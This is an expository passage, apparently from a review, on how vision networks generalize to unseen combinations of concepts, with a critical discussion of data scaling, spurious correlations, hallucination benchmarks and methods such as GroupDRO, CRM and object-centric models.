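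Averaging over concepts can also hide a failure. If a network names every shape in the withheld combinations correctly and every colour incorrectly, its average score is 50%, but its exact match, the share of examples with every concept correct, is zero. Exact match can make small errors look large. If a network is 90% accurate on each of four concepts and its errors are independent, its exact match is only 66%. Reporting both figures avoids both problems.

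Averages over pairs of concepts can also hide failures on particular pairs. Camposampiero and colleagues withheld combinations of two concepts at a time, and ResNet-18 averaged 90% on Shapes3D across all the pairs. On dSprites, they tested only shape with size, and 14 of the 18 networks without separate parts for each concept scored 0%, though most of these had scored almost perfectly on familiar combinations. Random guessing would score about 6%, so these networks were probably answering with combinations they had seen. Shape and size were also hard to recombine in the other datasets, including Shapes3D, where easier pairs such as object colour and size kept the average high.

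## How much compositional structure current training produces

When a network fails on withheld combinations, the usual remedy is more training data. Adding pictures of the same combinations has a very different effect from adding pictures of new ones. Uselis and colleagues varied the two separately in their 2025 study of data scaling. In their grids, two concepts have $n$ values each, and every value appears in $k$ combinations during training. They trained a ResNet-50, a medium-sized residual network, from random weights to identify the value of each concept. They deliberately made the test lenient, for instance by choosing the point in each training run with the highest test accuracy.

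### More pictures or more combinations

With $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, training covers six of the nine cells. The networks were nearly 100% accurate on new pictures of those six, but accuracy dropped by between 27% and 95% on the other three. On coloured digits, accuracy in naming the digit fell by about 78%, to roughly 22%, which is below the 33% expected from guessing. The missing cells again create a shortcut that would explain this, because a network that uses colour as evidence learns to rule out the one digit that never had that colour in training. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one concept dropped much less, by between 3% and 17%. Perhaps the networks recognized the easier concept by itself and used it to help guess the harder one.

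Uselis and colleagues then increased the number of pictures, from 7,500 to 30,000 in two collections and up to 120,000 in two others. Even with four times the data, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower. But this test was nearly impossible to pass because it used $k = 1$, which makes the training set a diagonal dataset. The two readouts then train on matching labels, so by the earlier counting argument their accuracies on the missing cells average at most 50%, apart from luck, and a drop of about 50 points was certain in advance. The paper's appendix includes a fairer test, on the MPI3D photographs with $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, and more pictures didn't help there either.

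More combinations did help. All the networks in the table trained on 60,000 pictures, so covering more combinations meant fewer pictures of each.

| Collection | Combinations seen per value | ResNet-50, unseen combinations | Vision transformer, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| coloured digits | 4 of 10 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| coloured digits | 8 of 10 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| abstract sprites | 13 of 14 | 80.1% | 66.0% |

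On the digits, doubling the number of combinations raised the ResNet's accuracy by 29 points, even though it halved the number of pictures per combination from 1,500 to 750. The sprites are irregular outlines that Uselis and colleagues drew to be hard to tell apart. On these sprites, one unseen combination per value was enough to cause many errors.

### Three phases

Uselis and colleagues examined the networks' representations on a balanced set of pictures covering all combinations. They describe three phases, which depend on the share of combinations in the training data.

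| Share of combinations in training | Concepts readable by a linear probe | Sums of concept vectors | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to about 10% | below 80% | poor fit | at chance |
| about 25% to 75% | about 100% | improving fit | 60% to 80% |
| above about 75% | about 100% | $R^2$ above 0.8, concepts nearly orthogonal | above 90% on most collections |

In the first phase, the features are spurious, meaning they don't reliably distinguish the values of each concept. In the second, probes can decode both concepts, but additive structure becomes strong only in the third. The boundaries are approximate (the paper also gives 10% as the start of the second phase), and the phases are better seen as parts of a gradual improvement in fit than as separate states.

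The third phase requires far more combinations than the theory of additive representations does. On a 10 by 10 grid, 20 well-chosen combinations are enough to construct a correct readout if the representation is already additive, but an ordinary network needed more than 75 of the 100 to learn such a representation. Most of the data is therefore needed for the encoder to learn the additive representation, which the theory assumes it already has.

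In this design, the share of the grid covered in training affects the strength of the spurious correlation as well as the variety of the data. Knowing the colour narrows the shape down from $n$ values to $k$, so the two concepts share $\log_2(n/k)$ bits of information. That is 3.3 bits when training covers 10% of the grid, 2 bits at 25% and 0.4 bits at 75%. The additive phase may therefore begin when the spurious correlation has become too weak to be useful, and these experiments can't separate that explanation from the effect of variety.

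One result suggests that having more values helps in itself. When Uselis and colleagues kept $k$ fixed and added values, accuracy on unseen combinations improved on all four collections they tested this way, even though the concepts became more strongly correlated. With $k = 2$, for example, going from 4 values to 10 raises the shared information from 1 bit to 2.3 bits and lowers the share of the grid used in training from 50% to 20%. So 75% isn't the threshold for every number of values.

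A robot that learned to carry out commands also generalized better to new commands when its vocabulary was larger. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) compared vocabularies of different sizes, training the robot on a third of the possible commands each time. With 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, the robot succeeded on 85.1% of the commands it had not been trained on. With 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns, it succeeded on 29%. The robot also had only 16 training commands with the smaller vocabulary, compared with 60 with the larger one, so the number of examples may explain part of the difference.

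### Gaps in web-scale data

When a model trains on pictures from the web, nobody chooses which combinations of objects and attributes it sees. Uselis and colleagues counted how often nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures. Most pairs never occurred. Pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent, although all four words are common.

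An empty cell in this table is weaker evidence than an empty cell in an experiment, because a caption may not mention that the seat is tiny, and some combinations, such as an electric apple, hardly matter. A sparse grid can also be connected, because an adjective like "small" goes with thousands of nouns, which links their rows. A connected grid is enough to determine the parts of an additive representation. But if web-trained encoders need as much coverage as the networks in the experiments, LAION-400M provides far too little.

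### How additive pretrained encoders are

Uselis and colleagues tested four pretrained encoders: a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, two models from the DINO family and a large CLIP model. They estimated a vector for each concept value from two combinations per value and used these vectors to classify the remaining combinations. A perfectly additive encoder would have made no errors. No model achieved this, but in every collection the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one concept. CLIP did best on colour, and the larger DINO model did best on shape, size and orientation.

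Ordinary readouts trained on part of the grid, with the encoder frozen, also improved as the training set included more combinations. The table shows their average accuracy on unseen combinations of the abstract sprites. The first figure in each cell is for a linear readout and the second is for a readout with two hidden layers.

| Encoder | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
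| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 59% / 55% | 67% / 65% | 75% / 75% | 79% / 82% |
| DINO, large transformer | 68% / 70% | 78% / 83% | 84% / 91% | 86% / 95% |
| CLIP, large transformer | 61% / 64% | 70% / 74% | 75% / 79% | 76% / 84% |

With 93% of the combinations, the more flexible readout on the DINO features beat the linear one by 9 points, so the features contained information that was not arranged linearly. With 25% of the combinations, the advantage was only 2 points. A flexible readout evidently needs broad coverage to use such information. Pretraining still helped, since all the pretrained encoders did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

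In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues surveyed many more encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP (Google's counterpart to CLIP) and DINO families, using images from dSprites, MPI3D and a dataset of rendered animals in different surroundings. The projected and whitened $R^2$ was about 0.4 to 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for an encoder with random weights. These ranges span several datasets, and on each one every trained model scored higher than the random encoder. Where the random encoder scored 0.42, however, training added at most about 0.18. Sums of concept vectors account for roughly half of the variation in the directions that the probes use. These scores aren't comparable with the values above 0.8 in the third phase, because the 2025 study used neither projection nor whitening.

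The directions were closer to the ideal. The average similarity was about 0.09 to 0.12 between vectors for different concepts and 0.53 to 0.55 between vectors for values of the same concept. The theory doesn't require values of one concept to be orthogonal. If sizes lie along a line, for instance, their vectors should be nearly parallel. Ordered concepts such as size and position took up at most four dimensions and often no more than two.

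Uselis and colleagues also trained linear probes on 10% of all combinations and tested them on another 10%. On each of the three collections, encoders with a higher $R^2$ tended to be more accurate on the unseen combinations, and the random encoder was near the bottom on both measures. The trend persisted when they changed the share of combinations used to train the probes.

This correlation doesn't prove that additive structure causes the better accuracy. Encoders trained on more or better data may represent every concept more clearly, which could raise both numbers. Many of the encoders are also closely related, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Both numbers also depend on the same probes. If a probe finds a poor direction for a concept, its accuracy falls and the projection that precedes the $R^2$ calculation gets worse. The trend also appeared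 when the researchers used captions instead of trained probes as readouts, which makes it less likely that the shared probes fully explain the correlation.

The larger problem for spurious correlations is that the probes were trained on a random 10% of a large grid of combinations. This leaves the concepts almost uncorrelated, so colour is of little use for predicting shape. The result shows that readouts transfer better from some encoders than from others under these conditions. It doesn't show what would happen after training on only red circles and green squares, where a shape readout can rely on colour even if the codes for the two concepts are perfectly separate and orthogonal. The encoders' own training data may also have included the "unseen" combinations.

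### Image generators

A generator has to produce a new combination rather than recognize it. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise from it step by step. The models had about 90 million parameters and were trained on rendered scenes from three 10 by 10 grids of combinations. In the first grid, a sphere and a cube each had one of ten colours. In the second, one to ten spheres shared one of ten colours. In the third, a sphere in one of ten colours stood at one of ten angles from a brown sphere. They withheld up to eight of the ten combinations for each value and kept the total number of training pictures about the same. A separate network judged whether each generated picture matched the request.

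In all three grids, accuracy on withheld combinations fell as more of them were withheld. It fell least for the colours of the two objects and most for angles, even though the models remained accurate on familiar combinations of both kinds. The models tended to draw purple objects as red or blue, and often drew one sphere too many or too few, so they had partly learned these concepts. Angle errors followed no clear pattern. In a more realistic version with pairs of everyday objects, the models often drew only one of the two.

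Accuracy on withheld combinations rose in all three grids as the training set grew from 10,000 to 100,000 pictures. Each value still appeared in at least two combinations, whereas in the data-scaling test with the 60% to 80% drops, each appeared in only one. The two results aren't directly comparable because generating and classifying are different tasks, but this one counts against a general rule that more pictures of the same combinations don't help.

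Jeong and colleagues call the decline a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models, which goes further than their evidence. They withheld combinations only when training small models. In their one experiment with a large public model, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on 1,500 captioned pictures without withholding any combinations. The model got better at spatial relations and worse at counting. Stable Diffusion 3 scores above 80% on requests for single objects and often below 50% on requests for several. Combinations missing from its training data could contribute to that gap, but nobody can easily check which ones the data contained.

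### Backgrounds and hallucinated objects

Models trained on web data also pick up associations between objects and their usual surroundings. A standard test is Waterbirds, for which researchers pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water or land. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 version of CLIP had an average accuracy of 90.8% but only 44.9% in its worst group, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

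In *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the representations of a larger CLIP model. On average, landbirds on water were closer to the caption "a photo of a waterbird" than waterbirds on land were. Their distance measure accounts for how widely each group of pictures is spread, which CLIP's own matching score doesn't, so the result doesn't directly show how often CLIP misclassifies these birds. But it suggests that the background contributes heavily to where CLIP places a picture, even though the survey found different concepts to be nearly orthogonal in such encoders. Orthogonal directions don't prevent this, because a caption can point partly along both the bird direction and the water direction.

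The same associations can lead models that answer questions about pictures to hallucinate objects. The unlearning study tested whether three small open models could tell if an object was in a photograph. The photographs fell into four groups, according to whether the object was present and whether its usual context was. The last column comes from a separate benchmark, Causal-HalBench, which compares original pictures with altered ones.

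| Model | Accuracy, overall | Accuracy, worst group | Hallucination rate on Causal-HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.4% | 32.0% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 62.7% | 46.3% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8% | 47.5% | 11.6% |

In a further test, the researchers used only pictures that showed an object's usual context without the object. An unmodified model, which the researchers don't name, wrongly indicated that the object was present in 61.2% of pictures where a mask covered it, 64.8% where software had removed it and filled the gap, and 56.0% where it had never been present. The last figure is the strongest evidence because those photographs have no traces of editing. The researchers chose the pictures to provoke such errors, so these rates don't apply to ordinary photographs. The much lower rates on Causal-HalBench also show that the results depend heavily on the test. The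 researchers don't claim that object-background correlations are the only cause of the errors.

These tests cover only associations that someone thought to look for. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) searches for others by comparing the pictures that a model ranks highest for a word with the whole collection. It uses machine-generated captions of every picture to find features that are unusually common or rare among the top pictures. When Apple's AIMv2 ranked photographs of faces for the word "good", smiling faces were overrepresented at the top. For "person", the share of Asian women was 18.7 percentage points higher among the top pictures than in the collection, and the share of Asian men was 16.9 points higher. Of 15 such associations in AIMv2, SigLIP and CLIP models, 14 had the same direction in a second collection of faces, so they probably come from the models rather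 than one set of photographs. A developer who measured compositional structure with a list of concepts like shape and colour would have missed all of them.

### Whether scale is enough

The case for scale is stronger than the data-scaling study alone suggests. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that increasing data and model size was enough for standard networks to generalize over tasks with shared parts. The result held for different ways of describing the tasks to the network. However, an older language study, *-CFQ* (2020), found that larger training sets continued to help but compositional generalization remained difficult at every size tested.

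Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence from real photographs in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They searched the training data of several CLIP models and selected test pictures whose objects had all appeared there, but never all together. Given a caption, the models found the right picture about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones. Success depended on how common the objects were individually. For two objects that appear $f_1$ and $f_2$ times in training, the predictor was the geometric mean $\sqrt{f_1 f_2}$, so a pair with frequencies of 10,000 and 100 counts as 1,000. The geometric mean is the natural choice if the model recognizes each object independently and has to get both right. One rare object therefore lowers the predicted success rate for the combination, however common the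 other is.

This is evidence of recombination at scale, but the test is lenient in some ways. The search counted an object only if it appeared in both the caption and the output of an image-tagging program, so some "new" combinations may have appeared in training unnoticed. With three or more objects, every pair may have appeared together in training even if the full set never did. A model counted as successful if the right picture was among its ten best matches out of 1,000 or 5,000, and recognizing one unusual object may be enough for that. Wiedemer and colleagues tested only which objects were present and expect matching attributes to several objects may be harder to predict.

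The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The result in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* holds only if the training data sufficiently cover the space of tasks, and Uselis and colleagues also find that coverage is what matters. It is unclear whether a larger collection from the web provides that coverage. Suppose one picture in a billion shows a certain combination. A random sample of 400 million pictures has a 33% chance of including it, and a sample of 4 billion has a 98% chance. For a combination a hundred times rarer, the chances are 0.4% and 4%. A larger collection therefore adds many moderately rare combinations but few of the very rare ones. A system that can recombine parts doesn't need to see every combination, but the experiments with small networks suggest that it may need to see many of them before it learns to recombine.

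Very large models can still fail on simple combinations when one part strongly predicts the other. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked the models to count. A three-legged chicken combines a familiar animal with a familiar number, but the two hardly ever occur together. The models answered every question about the original pictures correctly, but their accuracy averaged 17.05% on the altered ones and 1.01% on birds with an extra leg.

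The models could have scored perfectly on the originals without counting, since a model could answer "two" for any chicken from memory. Poor counting alone would produce a variety of wrong numbers on the altered pictures, but 75.7% of the answers were the familiar ones. Hiding the background raised accuracy by about 21 points, and writing the subject's name on the picture lowered it by 2 to 6. Longer reasoning helped up to a point, with accuracy on some of the questions peaking at about 40%. All five models date from 2025 or earlier. The scale of training at that time had not removed such shortcuts, but these results don't measure how often the much stronger systems of late 2026 still take them.

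## Methods for training networks to separate the parts

Ordinary training doesn't fully separate the parts of a picture, so researchers have tried to change it. Earlier sections described forced rendering, training on more of the grid, and penalties that encourage conditional independence and factorized support. Other methods change the training objective, the pictures or the architecture. All of these methods have to be judged against two simpler remedies that don't separate the parts: giving rare combinations more weight and retraining the readout on balanced data.

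### Reweighting groups and retraining the readout

A group is one cell of the grid, such as waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds data. The simplest remedy weights each picture by the inverse of its group's size. If one group has 50 pictures and another has 3,500, a picture from the small group counts 70 times as much.

Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO), published in 2020, instead adjusts the weights $q_g$ during training. The network minimizes the weighted sum of the groups' losses $L_g$, and after each step the weights change to

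$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}},$$

so that weight moves towards the groups with the highest loss. With $\eta = 0.01$, a group whose loss stays 1 above another's gains a factor of $e \approx 2.7$ on it in 100 steps. Both kinds of reweighting need a group label for every training picture.

Last-layer retraining (2022) needs fewer labels. Developers train a network as usual, freeze the encoder, and fit a new linear readout on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group.

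*Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini et al., 2024) compares these remedies on a ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group was 70.8% with ordinary training, 91.4% with GroupDRO and 92.3% with last-layer retraining. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize hair colour and gender was a spurious cue, the figures were 41.7%, 88.9% and 88.3%, in the same order.

A new readout can help this much only if the encoder already represents the task cue. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds. Linear readouts could predict both the bird and the background well from its frozen representation. With this same encoder, a readout for the bird reached 60.2% accuracy in the worst group after training on the usual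 biased data, and 82.9% after training on pictures with balanced backgrounds.

The two cues were not in separate coordinates. When the researchers kept only the 100 coordinates that responded most to the bird rather than the background, the readout trained on biased data improved only to 67.7%. But a readout can cancel the background by combining coordinates, as in the earlier example with $z = (s + 2b,\; s - 2b)$.

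Darbinyan and colleagues also trained a linear autoencoder to split the representation into a part for the bird, a part for the background and a remainder. A readout trained on biased data reached 78.7% from the bird part and 81.7% from that part's 20 main directions. Separating the cues therefore worked about as well as balancing the data without separating them. It didn't reduce the need for labels either, since the autoencoder needed background labels and rebalanced data.

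If a readout can classify every training picture correctly, reweighting the pictures does not change the maximum-margin solution, which depends on where the pictures lie. Reweighting then matters only if something keeps training from reaching that solution, such as early stopping or a penalty on large network weights. GroupDRO, for example, relies on strong regularization. Reweighting also cannot help a group that has no training pictures.

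### An additive classifier for missing combinations

Compositional Risk Minimization (CRM), the method of Mahajan and colleagues, is designed for groups with no training pictures. It needs labels for both cues. It assumes that the probability of a picture $x$, given its shape $s$ and colour $c$, has the form

$$p(x \mid s, c) = \frac{1}{Z(s, c)} \exp\big(-E_1(x, s) - E_2(x, c)\big).$$

The energy $E_1(x, s)$ is low when the picture fits the shape, and $E_2(x, c)$ is low when it fits the colour. The constant $Z(s, c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If the pictures in each cell form a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same covariance, this assumption is equivalent to linear factorization of the clouds' centres. The differences between concepts don't have to be orthogonal, because the method infers the missing cell rather than relying on a boundary fitted without it.

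Training fits a classifier that predicts the whole combination. Its score for a cell is

$$-E_1(x, s) - E_2(x, c) + \log p(s, c) - B(s, c),$$

where $p(s, c)$ is the cell's share of the training data and $B(s, c)$ a learned offset. The energies come from a linear layer on top of a pretrained network. After training, CRM replaces the training shares with equal shares for all cells, including the missing ones. The missing cells have no learned offset, so CRM computes new offsets from the $n$ training pictures $x_i$:

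$$B^*(s, c) = \log \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\big(-E_1(x_i, s) - E_2(x_i, c)\big)}{\sum_{(s', c')} \exp\big(-E_1(x_i, s') - E_2(x_i, c') + \log p(s', c') - B(s', c')\big)}.$$

The inner sum covers the training cells and estimates how common a picture like $x_i$ is in training, up to a constant. Dividing by it corrects for the training mixture, so the average estimates $Z(s, c)$ up to the same constant. A wrong offset would make the classifier choose the missing cell too often or too rarely. The predicted probability of a shape is the sum of the probabilities of all cells with that shape.

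An example from Mahajan and colleagues shows why ordinary training fails here. Two attributes $z_1$ and $z_2$ are each 1 or −1, and the inputs scatter around the point $(z_1, z_2)$ with a variance of 1 in each direction. Training omits the group at $(-1, -1)$. Consider a test input exactly at that point. The two neighbouring groups are equally far away, and the third training group, at $(1, 1)$, slightly favours $z_1 = 1$. The best possible classifier for the training distribution therefore gives $z_1 = -1$ a probability of

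$$\frac{e^{-2}}{2e^{-2} + e^{-4}} \approx 0.47,$$

and gets the input wrong. More data from the same three groups can't change this. With the fourth group included, the probability is $(1 + e^{-2})/(1 + 2e^{-2} + e^{-4}) \approx 0.88$.

Mahajan and colleagues prove that CRM gives the correct probabilities for new combinations if the additive form holds, the classifier matches the training distribution exactly, the developer knows how common each combination will be in use, and the new combinations lie in what they call the discrete affine hull of the training cells. Each cell can be written as a list of zeros and ones that marks its shape and colour. A new cell is in the hull if its list is a weighted sum of the training lists, with weights that add up to one and may be negative. For example, the green circle is the red circle plus the green square minus the red square. On a strictly diagonal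 grid, where all circles are red and nothing else is, the hull contains no new cells, because every weighted sum contains equal amounts of circle and red. Mahajan and colleagues also prove that generalization beyond the hull is impossible without further assumptions.

The hull grows quickly when there are many concepts. For $m$ concepts with $d$ values each, $2c(md + d \log d)$ randomly drawn combinations put the entire grid in the hull with probability above $1 - 1/c$, provided $d$ is large enough. If $d = 10$ is large enough, about 1,700 of the million combinations of six concepts would put the entire grid in the hull with 90% probability.

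The researchers tested the method by withholding one group at a time and averaging the results across groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy first with one group withheld, then with all groups present. Logit correction adjusts a network's scores for how common each group is. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs in different surroundings, and MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | Logit correction | CRM |
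|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% / 62.3% | 42.3% / 87.3% | 75.5% / 88.7% | 78.7% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | 39.0% / 52.0% | 67.8% / 91.0% | 57.4% / 90.0% | 81.8% / 89.0% |
| MetaShift | 60.5% / 63.0% | 63.8% / 80.7% | 68.2% / 80.0% | 73.4% / 74.7% |
| MultiNLI | 7.5% / 68.0% | 34.3% / 57.0% | 54.3% / 74.3% | 58.7% / 74.7% |

With all groups present, CRM has no consistent advantage. With one withheld, it lost 7 points on Waterbirds while GroupDRO lost 45. Its lead over logit correction is small on Waterbirds and large on CelebA, and in a version of CelebA with five attributes it was 28.9 points ahead of the next best method. Keeping the learned offsets instead of replacing them reduced CRM's accuracy on Waterbirds from 78.7% to 55.7%. But withholding one group of four is the easiest case for a method that adds up parts, because the missing group can be worked out from the other three,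 like the fourth corner of a parallelogram.

### Cutting pictures apart and recombining them

One can also make pictures for the rare cells instead of changing the objective. Decompose-and-Compose (DaC), by Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues, starts from an ordinarily trained network and the training pictures it classifies most confidently. For each picture, an attribution map estimates how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. The method hides the least important pixels in steps of 20% of the picture and records the loss. The loss stays low until the mask reaches pixels that the prediction depends on, then rises steeply. The method stops masking where the steep rise begins, which splits the picture into a hidden part and a visible part.

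The method then takes two pictures with different labels, replaces the region that determines the label in the second with the corresponding region from the first, and fills any gap with the average colour. The new picture keeps the label of the first. For example, combining a waterbird on water with a landbird on land gives a waterbird on land. Finally, DaC retrains the last layer on the original and combined pictures. The encoder doesn't change, so DaC composes new training data without making the network's representations compositional.

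An attribution map shows which part of a picture a network relies on, such as the bird or the background. MaskTune, an earlier method, assumes that this part is spurious, but Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues found that whether it is depends on the dataset. On Waterbirds, the network gave more weight to the bird. On Dominoes, where each picture contains a handwritten digit and a photograph and the photograph determines the label, it gave more weight to the digit. They therefore train one version under each assumption and, for the whole dataset, keep the one with the higher worst-group accuracy on the validation set. DaC doesn't need group labels for its training pictures, but it does for validation, where they supply the information about the intended cue that a biased training set lacks.

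With this help, DaC reached 92.3% on Waterbirds, the same as last-layer retraining. It scored higher on MetaShift (78.3% against 72.8%) and lower on CelebA (81.9% against 88.3%). Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues designed the method for bias cues that occupy their own part of the picture. In CelebA, hair volume also correlates with hair colour, and dividing up the pixels cannot separate the two. The method would fail on the shapes and colours of the grid for the same reason.

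### Repainting the background

DaC can only reuse backgrounds that are already in the dataset. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses an image generator to make new ones. A detector receives the class name and draws a box around the matching object, and a segmentation program traces the object's outline inside the box. A diffusion model then repaints everything outside the outline four times, following descriptions such as a misty lake or a forest floor. The method discards a picture if the detector can no longer find the object in it.

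Here, someone has to tell the detector to look for a bird, so the class name determines which region matters. This information is missing from a diagonal dataset. The detector, the segmentation program and the generator also add knowledge from their own training data.

Repainting changes the balance of the groups. The Waterbirds training set used here contains 1,074 waterbirds, of which only 56 are on land. Two of the four descriptions are of land, so repainting adds 2,148 images of waterbirds on land.

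The network first trains without class labels. It receives two versions of each object with different backgrounds and learns to give them similar representations, while giving different objects dissimilar ones. It then learns the classes using group labels, with equal weights for all groups during the first two passes through the data and GroupDRO after that. The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Yadav and colleagues report, some of which come from earlier papers. Their NICO++ subset contains foxes and wolves, and its test pictures show surroundings that are absent from the training pictures.

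| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| GroupDRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Decompose-and-Compose | 92.4% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| Repainted backgrounds | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

On Waterbirds, the last three methods are tied. On NICO++, the lead over last-layer retraining is 0.1 points, and both results vary by almost 4 points between runs. Only the MetaShift result suggests a real advantage.

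Yadav and colleagues also removed parts of the method to test which mattered. Without the contrastive stage, accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 89.6%, so GroupDRO did no better with the repainted pictures than without them. The largest drop, to 85.8%, came from training all layers at the same speed in the second stage. Normally the early layers change more slowly, which protects what they learned before. This drop agrees with the earlier evidence that later training can spoil a good representation.

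### One module for each change

Modular networks build the separation into the architecture. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) tested them on handwritten characters, small photographs of objects, and faces. They trained the networks on clean pictures and on pictures with one of six corruptions, including blur, noise and rotation, then tested them on 160 combinations of two to six corruptions.

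The researchers first trained a network on clean pictures and froze it. For each corruption, they then trained an extra layer to turn the representation of a corrupted picture into that of the clean one. They briefly tried the layer at every position in the network and kept the most accurate position. At test time, they inserted the layers for whichever corruptions were present. They compared this method with ordinary training on all the single corruptions, and with training that also pulled together a picture's representations under different corruptions to make them invariant.

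The modular networks had the highest average accuracy in almost every comparison, while encouraging invariance improved accuracy only slightly over ordinary training. On the handwritten characters, networks that responded more similarly to the single corruptions were no more accurate on combinations. A network can learn to ignore blur and rotation separately, but that training does not determine how it responds to a picture with both.

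The comparison favours the modular network, however, because it was given the corruptions in each test picture and the other networks were not. The results also depended heavily on where the layers were placed. Mason and colleagues ran three random seeds and chose one to present, and with another seed the modular networks did substantially worse on faces. The method also requires the same picture with and without each corruption, which is easy to arrange for blur but hard for the background of a photograph. The experiments suggest that known parts are worth building into a network, but they don't help to find those parts.

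### One code for each object

Object-centric models, such as the Slot Attention model described earlier, are designed to separate the parts by giving each object its own slot. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models can recombine what they have learned. They used realistic rendered scenes with one or two animals, drawn from 32 kinds, against one of 10 backgrounds. Each network was trained from scratch and had to fill separate slots for the animals and the background. An answer counted as correct only if every label was right.

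| Unseen combinations | Slot Attention, with labels | Transformer, with labels | Transformer, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal and background | 0.002% | 0.008% | 7.9% |
| animal and texture | 53.2% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| two animals | 98.0% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

Every network was at least 99.8% accurate on familiar combinations. Slots therefore did not protect against the bias that matters most here, between an object and its background. The animals never overlapped, so each one affected its own pixels, which made that task easy.

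Brady and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. Suppose a decoder generates each picture from the slots and, in the simplest case, adds up one contribution per slot. Then the effect of changing one slot doesn't depend on the others, so that for slots $k \neq l$

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_k\, \partial z_l} = 0.$$

Training can impose this condition for all combinations of slots, even those that never occur in the data. An encoder works in the opposite direction and follows a more complicated rule. If a picture has two pixels with the values $a + b^2$ and $b$, the decoder adds a part for $a$ and a part for $b$. But to recover $a$, the encoder must subtract the square of the second pixel from the first. Brady and colleagues prove that when pictures have many more pixels than hidden properties, the corresponding condition on an encoder depends on what the pictures look like, including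 the unseen ones. No general penalty can impose it. The theory assumes that parts interact only in limited ways, and it doesn't prove that encoders must fail, as the result for two animals shows.

The decoder has two uses. In search, the encoder first estimates the slots for a new picture, and gradient descent then adjusts them until the decoder reproduces the picture. In replay, the decoder generates new scenes from randomly recombined slots, and the encoder is trained to recover those slots, much as DaC trains on recombined pixels. Both methods improved accuracy on unseen pairs of animal and background. For textures, only search was possible, because an animal and its texture share a slot. Starting from encoders with large-scale pretraining also helped a great deal, so a decoder isn't the only way to improve accuracy, but mainly reduces the amount of data needed.

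In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue that slots are unnecessary if a segmentation program can cut out the objects first. In scenes with 11 to 23 objects, one such program scored 63.8% for how well its outlines matched the objects, while the best slot-based model scored 29.9%. Their method, OCCAM, puts each region on a grey background, crops it and passes it to an unmodified CLIP model. To find the region that contains the object to be classified, the researchers tried two rules. One picks the region for which several models' predictions are least uncertain, and the other picks the region that gives the true label the highest probability. They measured classification by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and UrbanCars and by average accuracy on the two ImageNet collections.

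| Dataset | Whole picture | Least uncertain region | Region chosen with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9, mixed backgrounds | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, backgrounds | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

The paper's headline results use the true label, which isn't available in practice. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge this and present the results as a test of the outlines. An answer counts as correct if any region gives the right label. The researchers consider this rule a close approximation to classifying the true foreground object, but it is lenient when there are only two classes, since a model that guessed at random on each of five regions would score 97%. The realistic results are in the middle column, and they range from a very large gain on ImageNet-D to a loss on ImageNet-9. Separating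 the objects doesn't solve the hard part, which is choosing the relevant one.

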